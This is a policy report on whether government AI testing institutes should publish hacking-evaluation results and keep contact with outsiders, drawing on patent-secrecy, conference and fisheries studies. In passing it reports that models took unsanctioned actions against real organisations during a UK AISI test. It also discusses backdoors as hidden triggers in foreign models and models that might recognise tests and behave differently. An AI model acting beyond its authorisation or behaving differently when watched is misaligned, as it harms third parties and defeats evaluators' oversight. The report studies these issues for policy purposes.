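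When test results are not published, researchers cannot compare them with results from other tests. Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking skills, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. In UK AISI's test, the same two models went from no successes to complete success. Someone who saw only the AISI result might conclude that no target was safe, while someone who saw only Irregular's might think the improvement was more gradual.

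Governments without a testing institute are unlikely to get OpenAI to show them an unreleased model, so they depend on what others publish. Since the summer, Americans have likewise had to turn to a British report for a government's recent findings on an American frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier models by late 2025, and it says policymakers, industry leaders and the public need to understand these systems.

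Most people have no practical use for the details of a hacking test, but they do have an interest in whether officials act on evidence. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June, a published evaluation would have let outsiders judge whether the order made sense, instead of having to choose between the government's word and the company's.

### How publication improves the tests

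Readers can use published run counts to estimate a model's true success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy 12 times in a row. If its chance of success on each run were 74 per cent, it would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of doing this, so its true rate under those conditions was probably higher. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed the institute's easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A report that said only that both models "can" take over a network would hide this difference.

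Publication also lets outsiders see when testers revise their estimates. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. That change raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times, and anyone who had relied on the older figure could see that they needed to redo their plans. New and better models seem to have prompted the revision, so it doesn't show outside critics correcting the testers, but it does give readers reason to put wide margins around forecasts of this kind.

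Outsiders can check whether two evaluators' results agree, and ask why if they don't, only when both are published. In July, CAISI and the joint British-American assessment published slightly different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2. Outsiders can also check and reuse software that evaluators release. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop, for example, keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

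Publishing also forces testers to justify choices that colleagues might let pass. In its comparison of open-weight and closed models, UK AISI explains that it used 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. It reports that the full set, with a much larger budget for each task, gave the same pairings of open and closed models. It also concedes that its staff did not try especially hard to get the best out of the open-weight models and so probably underestimated them slightly. That admission gives critics a specific reason to argue that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than four months.

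The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also been open about its mistakes. After models took unsanctioned actions against real organisations during one of its tests, it disclosed that the exercise had covered seven models and 122 runs. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work still to do. A configuration mistake in the Zero Energy test had mixed two skills together, so the institute plans to separate them by running one version that starts the model outside the network and another that starts it with a foothold inside. If the institute had kept these changes private, other laboratories that run similar tests would have had to discover the same problems themselves.

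Writing and checking reports for publication takes time that testers could have spent on another model. Readers also misunderstand published results. Some coverage of Zero Energy contrasted the five months it took to build with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed to solve it, as if both measured the same work. Thesis9 pointed out that building a test is a different job from passing it, so the two figures do not compare human attackers with AI. The error spread because the result was public, but publication also allowed Thesis9 to correct it.

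### What silence tells an outsider

When a government publishes nothing about a model, the right conclusion for an outsider depends on why the government is silent. The numbers in the following example are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. A government test flags 16 of the dangerous models (80 per cent) and misses the other 4. It also wrongly flags 8 of the safe models (10 per cent) and clears the other 72. So 24 models receive a warning and 76 receive a clean report.

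Before hearing anything, an outsider should think that any given model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A clean report lowers that chance to

P(dangerous | clean) = 4 / (4 + 72) ≈ 5 per cent,

and a warning raises it to

P(dangerous | warning) = 16 / (16 + 8) ≈ 67 per cent.

If the government publishes nothing, the outsider's estimate stays at 20 per cent. If it publishes only clean results, an outsider who knows that it tested the model can infer from its silence that the model failed.

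| What the government publishes | What outsiders see | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All results | A clean report | 5% |
| All results | A warning | 67% |
| No results | Silence | 20% |
| Clean results only, on models known to have been tested | Silence | 67% |

A policy of publishing only good news therefore gives away the bad news as well, at least to attentive readers. It works as concealment only if outsiders are unsure whether a test took place, or whether the government would have announced a pass. Let *t* be the chance that the public would have heard about a clean result if there had been one. When the outsider hears nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is

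P(dangerous | silence) = (0.2 − 0.04*t*) / (1 − 0.76*t*).

This is 20 per cent at *t* = 0, 29 per cent at *t* = 0.5, 52 per cent at *t* = 0.9 and 67 per cent at *t* = 1. A little uncertainty about the policy makes silence much less informative, so officials who want to hide a bad result have a reason to keep the policy vague.

Suppose a government publishes all its results on foreign models and none on domestic ones. If readers are sure that officials follow this rule whatever the results, they learn nothing from the government's silence about a domestic model and should still put the chance that it is dangerous at 20 per cent. A buyer who sees a warning about a foreign model (67 per cent) and no report on a domestic one (20 per cent) will sensibly choose the domestic one. But 24 of every 100 domestic models would also have had warnings if their results had been published. Those models are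 as likely to be dangerous as the foreign one the buyer rejected, and the buyer cannot tell which they are.

If officials sometimes make an exception for a domestic model that did well, *t* rises above zero, and silence about other models suggests they may have done badly. Companies can have the same effect, because under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer whose model passed has a strong reason to say so. Silence from both the company and the government is therefore more worrying than silence from the government alone.

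CAISI's practice has been less one-sided than this, because both of its July reports on Chinese models compared them with American models. But the reports do not cover the newer American models released in the autumn. Although they are good evidence about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an American model's absence from them is no evidence that it is safe.

Real tests rarely give a simple pass or fail, and outsiders have other information, including what developers publish. Different numbers would change the percentages but not their order, as long as the test flags dangerous models more often than safe ones.

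### The case for secrecy

Some true findings, known to specialists as information hazards, are dangerous to publish, and a government's test results could be unusually dangerous. A novice who asks a model how to make a pathogen may get ten answers and be unable to tell which would work. A government report listing the questions the model had answered correctly would let the novice identify the right answers. An account of a successful jailbreak or a working attack would be just as useful to a criminal.

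Even a test's conclusion, published without details, can help an attacker choose a tool. UK AISI's comparison of open-weight models found that GLM-5.2 was the best of them at hacking when tested. It estimated that one long attack run cost $46, about half the price of the comparable closed models, and reported that safeguards had barely hindered the testers.

A criminal can download a few models and try them in an afternoon, but most of the organisations a criminal might attack will never test a model, so they depend far more on the published conclusion. Information hazards are a strong reason to withhold questions, answers and attack methods, and to delay a conclusion while someone fixes the flaw, but a weak reason to withhold the conclusion permanently. In the cryptography case of December 2026, the companies and agencies kept the names of the algorithms secret but still told the public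 how urgent the problem was.

Publication can also reveal what the state can detect. CAISI's duties include searching foreign models for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A hostile developer could learn what to avoid next time from a published list of searches that found nothing, and would know from a description of a discovered backdoor that the trick no longer worked. An intelligence agency might want to keep the discovery secret and watch how the adversary uses the backdoor.

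This argument for secrecy is convincing for test methods and for models that only a foreign military uses, but much less so for a model that hospitals and banks can download. Whoever built a backdoor already knows that it exists, so secrecy mainly protects the agency's methods and leaves users uninformed. A short warning not to use the model would reveal that the agency had found something, but not how.

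The strongest practical argument for withholding results is that it protects the testers' access to models. CAISI and UK AISI test unreleased models by invitation, and a developer that expected its failures to be made public might hand over the model later, with its safeguards on, or not at all. Close access let the testers find serious flaws in 2025. If publishing one report ended that access, the public would learn more about that model but be less protected from flaws in later ones.

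Some evidence counts against this fear. UK AISI published its unflattering finding about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks on 28 September 2026, and six weeks later its staff were testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release. OpenAI cooperated even though it knew the institute published bad news. But this is only one company, and the December report's findings matched OpenAI's own rating. A report that contradicted a developer's safety claims just before a launch would test the relationship more.

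The need for access justifies protecting trade secrets and giving a company time to fix a flaw and check the draft for errors. It may also justify keeping results private until the model's release, since few people outside the company can be harmed by using it before then. But it does not justify permanently withholding results about a model that millions of people use. If companies will cooperate only if results stay secret, they have a veto over what the public learns, and the government should ask for legal powers of access.

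The last argument against publication is that a model whose training data includes a published test will score too well on it. Detailed descriptions of a simulated network might also help future models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark on which no model in CAISI's July table had reached 60 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from training on similar material. But GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on Zero Energy, which was new and which it could not have seen beforehand, and this suggests that much of the improvement is real.

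So testers need to keep some tests private, but they only have to withhold the questions and answers. They can still publish the scores, the subjects covered and the margins of error. Outsiders can't check the withheld questions for mistakes, though testers can reduce this problem by publishing tests they no longer use.

All four arguments give good reasons to withhold something, usually the details and often the methods. They support withholding a conclusion about a model already in public use only while a fix is on its way or where the finding itself would expose an intelligence operation. An order to stop publishing reports altogether goes well beyond what these arguments support, though officials may have reasons they have not given.

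### What secrecy cost inventors in the Second World War

Nobody has measured how much research is lost when AI evaluations stay secret, but there is a good study of a similar loss in patents. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines what happened when the US Patent Office ordered thousands of inventors to keep their inventions secret during the Second World War.

From July 1940 the Patent Office could withhold a patent and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention. After 1941, an inventor who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, for inventions in radar, cryptography, synthetic materials and other fields. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of the orders still in force.

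Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because the government kept them secret after the war. His comparison groups included 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed and decided not to keep secret.

Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because officials had picked out the important inventions. On average, later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as others from the same field and year. Gross instead made use of the fact that most orders ended on the same day. A secret application from 1940 or 1941 took about two and a half years longer than usual to become a patent, while one from 1945 was hardly delayed. For each filing year *t* he estimated the gap

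*G*ₜ = (citations of secret patents) − (citations of comparable open patents).

If long secrecy did no harm, the gap should be the same for 1940 and 1945. The difference, *G*₁₉₄₅ − *G*₁₉₄₀, is the estimated harm from the extra years of secrecy. This estimate is valid only if officials chose which patents to keep secret in the same way throughout the war, and Gross found little sign that their standards had changed.

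Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited at least once. Gross estimates that the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and the difference then faded. A generation of inventions that would have built on the secret ones seems never to have appeared, although the secret inventions themselves were not permanently forgotten.

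Inventors who had received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without a government customer. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, compared with about 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents.

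As far as Gross could measure, the secrecy orders seem to have achieved their purpose by keeping new technical ideas out of print. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked them in the text of other patents and in millions of scanned books. Stems from secret patents did not become noticeably more common in either until 1945, when the orders ended. The study cannot show how much enemy governments learned in other ways, for example from spies.

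Gross found no detectable loss of later citations for firms that did research for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's wartime science agency. Those firms could ask for permission to share a secret invention with trustworthy people, especially military suppliers. Limited sharing may therefore prevent much of the damage, but this is weak evidence because these firms differed from others in many ways, including having the government as a customer.

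The orders were much easier to impose than to remove. Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but lifting the order early required all four to agree and took two to six months. The wartime science agency's records list only 311 of 4,837 orders as cancelled. A reviewer at another agency recalled asking whether each invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use it, but neither question addressed what other American inventors would lose.

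The finding that firms left the fields affected by patent secrecy orders is weak evidence about government AI testers, because the orders stopped inventors from making money, and a tester who may not publish has no product to sell. The lost follow-on work is a closer parallel, because researchers build on published tests as inventors build on patents. In wartime technology, a delay of two and a half years was long enough to lose a generation of follow-on inventions. Shorter delays could matter in AI, where open-weight models now catch up with the best closed ones in four to seven months. A report held back for half a year could reach defenders after attackers already had a comparable model.

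## What happens when evaluators cannot meet outsiders?

A testing center that publishes nothing can still learn a lot if its staff keep talking to outsiders. There is no reliable report that anyone stopped CAISI's staff from doing so in 2026. But in February 2025, managers at another Commerce Department agency told some of their scientists to cut off contact with foreigners. Economists have also measured what researchers lose when they cannot meet.

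### What people learn by talking

A developer's staff may know well before a release that a model can do something new. Testers who talk to them regularly can prepare for it, rather than learning of it from the launch announcement and starting work the day the public gets the model. Governments also give each other early warning. Britain's NCSC learned of the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 from the United States, so it could quickly tell journalists that the discovery was genuine.

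Much of what a good tester knows never gets written down. Reports give the settings that worked but usually leave out the ones that didn't. The two ExploitBench scores published for GLM-5.2 in July differed, and two people who had run the tests could probably explain why in one phone call. When NIST wrote AI 800-4, a document on what happens after AI systems go into use, it held workshops for practitioners as well as reviewing the literature, which suggests that practitioners knew things the literature did not contain.

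People also admit to mistakes in conversation that they would leave out of a report. Suppose that ten institutes use the same testing software, that it has a hidden flaw, and that each institute has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the flaw within a year. These figures are invented, and they assume that the institutes search independently and equally hard. If all ten share what they find, the chance that they learn of the flaw is

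1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

If one institute stops talking to the other nine, they still have a 61 per cent chance, while it has only 10 per cent. Withdrawing therefore hurts that institute far more than it hurts the others, unless it was doing most of the searching.

Meeting outsiders also helps a center hire. Few specialists will take a large pay cut to join a team they have never met, and a center whose staff never go to conferences has to rely on job advertisements. Standards also require meetings. Anyone can propose a way of reporting test results in a paper, but getting ten governments to adopt the same one takes negotiation, because some of them will have to compromise.

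### Four kinds of limit

A ban on contact with companies would do the most damage. Testers would lose access to unreleased closed models and the chance to help fix them. UK AISI and OpenAI had weekly exchanges in 2025, which would have been very slow by formal letter. The ban would matter less for open-weight models.

Independent researchers have no model to sell, so they are the most likely to tell a government that its test is badly designed. Evaluators who could not meet them could still read their papers, but would get the criticism after the test rather than before. CAISI would also lose its guest researchers.

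A ban on contact with foreign governments would end joint testing, such as the American and British work on models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Kimi K3. Joint work gives each government a second team to catch its errors. It also lets them share findings that neither could publish, so reading each other's published reports is a poor substitute.

Limits on press contact hurt the public more than the testers, who can do most of their work without talking to the press. Nobody with first-hand knowledge can explain a result or correct a mistaken story. News still gets out, but it is less reliable. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) described a dispute at CAISI's parent agency. Nearly all of the roughly dozen students and scientists interviewed asked for anonymity, some because they were federal employees without permission to speak, so readers could not judge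 how much each of them knew.

### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

The value of meetings is hard to measure because good researchers go to more of them. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) avoids this problem by studying a cancelled conference. The American Political Science Association (APSA) was due to open its annual meeting in New Orleans on 30 August 2012, with close to 3,000 presenters, but Hurricane Isaac forced it to cancel with less than 48 hours' notice. The organisers had already chosen the papers, so the economists knew exactly which ones would have been presented.

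They compared these papers with those from the APSA meetings of 2009 to 2011, and used the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar event that went ahead every year, to allow for anything else that changed in 2012. Their data covered 29,142 papers. The estimate has the form

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (M₁ − M₀),

where A is the share of APSA papers that anyone had cited and M is the same share for the Midwest meeting. The subscript 1 stands for 2012 and 0 for the three earlier years. The method assumes that the two sets of papers would have changed in the same way if the hurricane had missed New Orleans. The authors' and papers' measured characteristics had moved in parallel over the years, which supports that assumption, and the result held when the economists allowed for differences between individual authors.

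The cancellation lowered a paper's chance of being cited at least once within two years by about three percentage points, and within four years by about five. According to the study, holding a conference raises that chance by about 40 per cent. This implies that 17 or 18 papers in 100 would be cited within four years of a normal meeting, compared with 12 or 13 without one.

The organisers had already posted the printed programme to all participants, and authors had prepared their talks, so the loss came from missing the event itself. The full value of a conference, including the programme and the preparation, may be larger. Authors with little or moderate experience seemed to benefit mainly because presenting a paper helped them improve or finish it. Better-known authors gained citations from people who had attended the same session.

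De Leon and McQuillin report that a companion study of the same cancellation found participants became 16 per cent less likely to write a paper with another participant, and that new partnerships formed more often within existing cliques. But the participants did not produce fewer papers, even after adjusting for quality. The Iceberg's *Lost in the Storm*, a summary of that research on 17,468 academics, adds that conferences seem to match co-authors better, which leads to papers in higher-ranked journals.

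### Scientists on two sides of a war

The hurricane cancelled one year's meeting. A much longer break began in 1914, when the First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists continued to boycott their former enemies after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied how this affected research in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018).

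The economists first checked that the war had cut the flow of knowledge between the two sides. After 1914 scientists cited less recent work from abroad, and the titles of papers from different countries became less similar in meaning. They then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to more of the research it had relied on.

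The scientists who had depended on foreign work introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much among those who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines.

This study is weaker evidence about meetings in particular, because the war and boycott also interrupted the flow of publications. It is more relevant to a government that both stops publishing and stops talking to outsiders, or to a tester who loses access to the people doing the most advanced work, than to a cancelled trip.

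### Do the results apply to government testers?

Citations are a poor measure of a tester's work. UK AISI does its job if its report leads a company to fix a flaw, even if no academic cites that report. Some of the conference effect may also come from papers competing for attention, and a government gains nothing when one paper gets a citation that another would have received.

The finding about less experienced authors probably applies better to AI evaluators. Many of them have only a few years' experience, because testing frontier models is a young field. CAISI has perhaps six or seven specialists on each subject, so its evaluators have few colleagues who can criticise a draft. Outside feedback should help them at least as much as it helps junior political scientists.

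A ban would also cut off far more contact than the hurricane did, since the political scientists could still email or telephone one another and meet at the next conference. But government testers have formal channels that academics lack, including testing agreements and classified briefings, which might survive a ban on conferences. Nobody has estimated the net effect, so the 40 per cent figure cannot be used to predict how many flaws testers would miss.

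The wartime results suggest that evaluators most need contact with the companies that build frontier models, because the most advanced knowledge about those models is mostly inside a handful of companies, largely American ones. For CAISI, losing contact with them would resemble losing access to the top 1 per cent of research. Losing contact with foreign governments would probably hurt it less, though UK AISI has more money and staff than CAISI and publishes more about safeguards. A British tester barred from foreign contact would lose access to nearly all of the companies' knowledge.

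### From Paris to Seoul

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration. The delegation was to include no technical staff from the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, according to three unnamed sources in Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). A spokesperson told Reuters that the White House science office was sending Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan.

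No specific harm from this absence is known. A summit of around 100 countries is a poor place to learn how to test a model, and the institute's staff probably lost more from missing the conversations around the summit than from missing the summit itself. The institute was also losing its director and would soon face reports of mass dismissals, so any later loss of influence could have had several causes.

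The absence had ended by December 2025, when CAISI hosted an international network of government AI institutes in San Diego, alongside a major AI research conference. CAISI had founded the network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and made Britain its coordinator.

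The members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should say what a test is for before running it, include estimates of uncertainty, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they left other matters open, including how much to reveal about dangerous abilities and how strictly to standardise report templates.

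Attending gave the United States influence over the network's consensus. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, such as its draft guide to automated benchmark tests. When the network met again in Seoul in July 2026, it was completing its first guidance document, which members intend to complement existing guides, "most notably" the American AI 800-2. NIST presents its participation as a way to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence, which it could not do through the network if its evaluators were ordered to avoid foreigners.

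AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the United States as a member, but formal membership is easy to keep up and shows little about how often the testers talk. The three papers it describes on the open questions came from Singapore, Canada and France, not the United States. The Canadian institute argued for being as transparent as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. The French one advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. CAISI's silence since the summer is also hard to reconcile with what the network it founded agreed about reporting methods.

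### The order to the ocean agency

The clearest recent American example of a contact ban comes from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which forecasts the weather, manages fisheries and, like NIST, belongs to the Commerce Department. In the first week of February 2025, leaders of its fisheries service told staff to stop all contact with foreign nationals, including on treaties and catch limits, according to The Washington Post's *Scientists are on alert after some NOAA staff were ordered to stop* (2025).

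*Stop international work, Trump administration tells ocean agency* (Ryan, 2025) describes a broader pause across NOAA. An internal document listed the activities to stop indefinitely until political appointees had reviewed them: international travel, virtual meetings on international topics, expert working groups, and emails discussing policy positions with international organisations. Managers gave the order aloud in staff meetings but struggled to say what it covered, including whether it applied to emails about science. One fisheries employee told The Washington Post that colleagues had asked what to do about a postdoctoral researcher who was not a US citizen, and that nobody could answer.

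The exceptions began almost at once. An anonymous scientist told Ryan that career officials had persuaded the appointees to exempt the Pacific Salmon Commission, which divides commercial catches between the US and Canada. Managers also allowed "logistical/technical" emails. Rosenthal and Sullivan (2025) report in *‘It’s a circus’: Trump unleashes chaos at key US science agency* that some staff received an urgent clarification just after 1 a.m. on Friday, after 36 hours of uncertainty. Two former officials told Cusick (2025), in *NOAA ‘gag order’ restricts international fisheries engagement*, that by the following Tuesday staff could reply to foreign colleagues who had written without knowing about the ban.

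The Post reported that the limits on contact immediately stopped some work on setting annual seafood quotas. In March the administration also kept senior NOAA officials from speaking at two conferences where they would have met fishermen and seafood companies, according to *Top NOAA Fisheries officials no-show at 2 major conferences* (Cusick, 2025). The limits therefore affected contact with industry as well as foreigners, and the organisers had to rearrange their programmes.

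American delegations to fisheries negotiations also shrank. The US sent four people to the South Pacific fisheries meeting in February instead of the usual dozen or more, and only one to the preliminary sessions, according to Mongabay's *Under Trump, US retreats from global fisheries and oceans leadership* (2025). At most five went to the North Pacific meeting in March, down from eight a year earlier. Kelly Kryc, a former NOAA official, told Mongabay that much of the negotiating happens at smaller meetings during the year, and that showing up at the annual meeting is too late.

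These numbers don't isolate the effect of the order, because NOAA had also lost more than a tenth of its jobs by the spring and the administration was withdrawing from international bodies in general. The numbers also count delegates rather than damage to fish stocks or forecasts. But the episode is good evidence that cautious managers, given a vague order, will stop work that nobody meant to forbid.

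Something similar happened inside NIST in early 2026, when supervisors told researchers from abroad that they could stay for no more than three years, counting time already served. NIST researchers estimated that several hundred people there were not US citizens. The agency did not write to staff until 6 March, when its acting director said there was "no explicit ban" and no mandatory time limit, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026). By then some researchers had decided to leave, and the head of Icarus Quantum, which worked with NIST, had announced that the company would leave Colorado because it needed to find fabrication facilities elsewhere.

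A senior scientist told Physics Today that managers had suggested bringing in an American, having the foreign researcher train that person, and then letting the researcher go. That might work for a written procedure, but it is much less likely to work for a tabletop experiment that one person has built over several years or a testing system that only its author can repair. Neither outlet reported any effect on CAISI.

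### The case for keeping a distance

Contact can also do harm. The most serious danger is regulatory capture, which can happen without a bribe or even the promise of a job. A tester who spends months with a company's engineers may start to see problems as they do. If most of the tester's information comes from the company, the company also strongly influences which questions the tester thinks to ask. A tester who needs access to the next model has a reason to word the current report gently.

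No one has measured how often contact with the industry leads AI evaluators to soften or withhold criticism. METR has criticised Anthropic even though METR's staff have social ties to the industry, and UK AISI has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models. These cases show that contact does not always silence evaluators, but outsiders would struggle to spot a softened finding.

Meetings with outsiders could also lead to leaks. Evaluators may know what several rivals' unreleased models can do, and a careless remark at a conference could reveal one company's secrets to another. A foreign intelligence service might also find it easier to approach a scientist than to break into a secure computer. Fewer meetings would reduce both risks, but a ban would not stop evaluators from taking the same knowledge with them when they leave to join a company.

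The worry that outsiders will capture evaluators applies mainly to companies. If officials respond by barring testers from meeting academics, foreign institutes or journalists, they make capture more likely, because companies become the only outsiders testers hear from. The White House's testing framework had some of this problem in the summer of 2026. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that companies were helping to shape a process whose details remained largely confidential. Critics who had not seen the rules could hardly offer a competing view.

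Governments have several ways to reduce these risks without ending contact.

| Measure | Which risk it reduces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on contact | Influence and leaks through meetings | Loses warnings, know-how and joint work; unrecorded contact may continue |
| Published meeting logs | Unequal access that nobody can see | Records who met, but not whether anyone gave way |
| Recusal from particular tests | Bias from old jobs, shares or friendships | Removes the person who knows that company best |
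| Cooling-off period before joining a tested company | Hope of a future job there | Makes recruitment harder; does nothing about friendships or the need for access |

Meeting logs are the easiest of these measures to adopt. A legislator who saw forty meetings with developers and two with independent researchers could ask why, though the imbalance would not prove capture. The evaluator would need to delay publishing some entries, since a sudden run of meetings with one company could reveal an unreleased model or an unfixed flaw. The log would not need to include what people said.

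Recusal is harder on a small team. If CAISI has seven people working on hacking and one must stay away from a former employer's model, the team loses a seventh of its staff for that test, and possibly the person who would have found the flaw. A workable compromise is to let that person explain the company's systems to colleagues but take no part in scoring or writing up the results.

A narrow ban can still make sense. Testers have little reason to socialise with a company's executives while deciding whether its model failed, and an agency may have to forbid contact with someone it suspects of spying. Such a ban needs a named target, an end date and exceptions planned in advance. The restrictions on NOAA's staff in February 2025 had none of these, and staff had to argue afterwards for an exception for salmon work.

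## How do other regulators get and keep technical expertise?

Regulators in other industries have long faced the problem that the people who know a product best usually work for the company that makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, uses fees from drug companies to employ thousands of specialists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do most of the checking on its behalf. That arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

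The table compares these three with the two AI testing bodies and two other regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises many of the country's banks.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Source of money | Who tests | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (medicines) | 5,153 staff-years (2025) | $1.76bn | 77% company fees | Companies run trials; FDA staff check the data | Reviews of approved drugs |
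| NRC | Roughly 2,350 (May 2026, estimate) | Just under $1bn | Mostly fees from plants and other licensees | Plant staff; NRC inspectors check | Most inspection reports, but not security details |
| FAA (Boeing office) | 42–47, about half of them engineers (2019–21) | – | Taxes | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Design approvals and safety orders |
| NHTSA | Roughly 550 (mid-2025) | – | Taxes | Carmakers; NHTSA tests a sample | Crash-test results and recalls |
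| Federal Reserve (bank supervision) | About 500 in Washington before cuts | – | The central bank's own income | Banks supply data; the Fed runs the stress tests | Stress-test results, but not examinations |
| CAISI | Perhaps 40 specialists | $10m, plus a temporary loan | Taxes | Its own staff | No legal duty to publish |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66m (about $88m) | Taxes | Its own staff | No legal duty to publish |

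These figures give only a rough sense of scale. The FDA figure includes support staff as well as scientists, and the NRC figure covers the whole agency. The table leaves out three budgets because they mostly pay for other things: air traffic control at the FAA, grants to states at NHTSA, and central banking at the Federal Reserve.

Pay rules differ as much as budgets do. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets the FDA pay scientists with scarce skills up to the president's salary of $400,000, about twice the top of CAISI's posted range. The FAA has had its own personnel system since the 1990s, and the Federal Reserve sets its own pay. The NRC can depart from some civil service rules, and a 2024 law allowed it to hire certain specialists directly at higher salaries. NHTSA mostly has to use the ordinary federal pay scale.

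Good working conditions can keep staff even where industry pays more. The NRC's inspector general credited the agency's pay progression, flexible hours, telework and benefits with helping it retain staff, according to FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report*. But slow hiring, also a problem at the EU AI Office, left posts empty for longer and risked losing applicants to other employers.

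Car regulation is the closest of the five to the American approach to AI, because carmakers do not need government approval before selling a new model. Each company certifies that its cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA then tests a sample, largely through contractors' laboratories. The Associated Press noted in its November story on CAISI, carried by ABC News, that government researchers analyse the crash data, share it with the public and set national standards. NHTSA can also order a recall if a car is dangerous, a power CAISI does not have over AI models.

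The Federal Reserve collects detailed data from the largest banks and uses its own models to estimate how they would fare in a severe recession. The law requires it to publish a summary of the results, so a bank cannot keep a bad result private. The Fed keeps its ordinary examinations confidential, partly because news of a bank's weaknesses could start a run on it.

### Fees that pay for drug reviewers

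Until 1992 taxpayers paid for the FDA's drug reviews. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the agency also charge companies fees. In the year to September 2025 the FDA spent $1.76 billion reviewing medicines, and fees covered 77 per cent of it, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

Each year the FDA calculates a revenue target, *T*. It starts from the previous year's amount and adjusts it for inflation, the expected number of applications and any new posts that Congress has agreed to fund. In 2025 *T* was $1.479 billion. The FDA aims to raise 80 per cent of it from a yearly fee on medicines already approved and 20 per cent from fees on new applications:

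yearly fee per medicine = 0.8*T* / expected number of paying medicines

fee per full application = 0.2*T* / expected number of paying applications.

A Federal Register notice set the fees for the year to September 2026 at $442,213 for each medicine and $4,682,003 for an application that needs clinical data. An application that does not need clinical data costs half as much. Two applications at the full fee bring in almost as much as CAISI receives in a year.

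In 2025 the FDA received the equivalent of about 119 full applications and excused about 51 of them from paying the fee. Most of those were for drugs for rare diseases, and about ten others came from small businesses applying for the first time.

The formula removes one financial incentive to approve drugs. Companies pay when they apply, whatever the FDA decides, and the FDA pools the money, so a reviewer's team does not lose funding by rejecting a drug. Approving an extra drug does not bring the agency more money either, because the FDA sets *T* first and then divides it among the payers. The fees also come from about 2,800 products, so no single medicine matters much to the budget.

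The industry still has influence over the system as a whole, because Congress has to renew it every five years. The current authority to collect fees expires on 30 September 2027. As earlier expiry dates approached, the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers, according to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies. BIO wants Congress to renew the fees, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but an agency that gets three-quarters of its review money from fees would struggle without them. At the end of September 2025, the FDA's reserves would have covered about eleven and a half weeks of fee-funded work.

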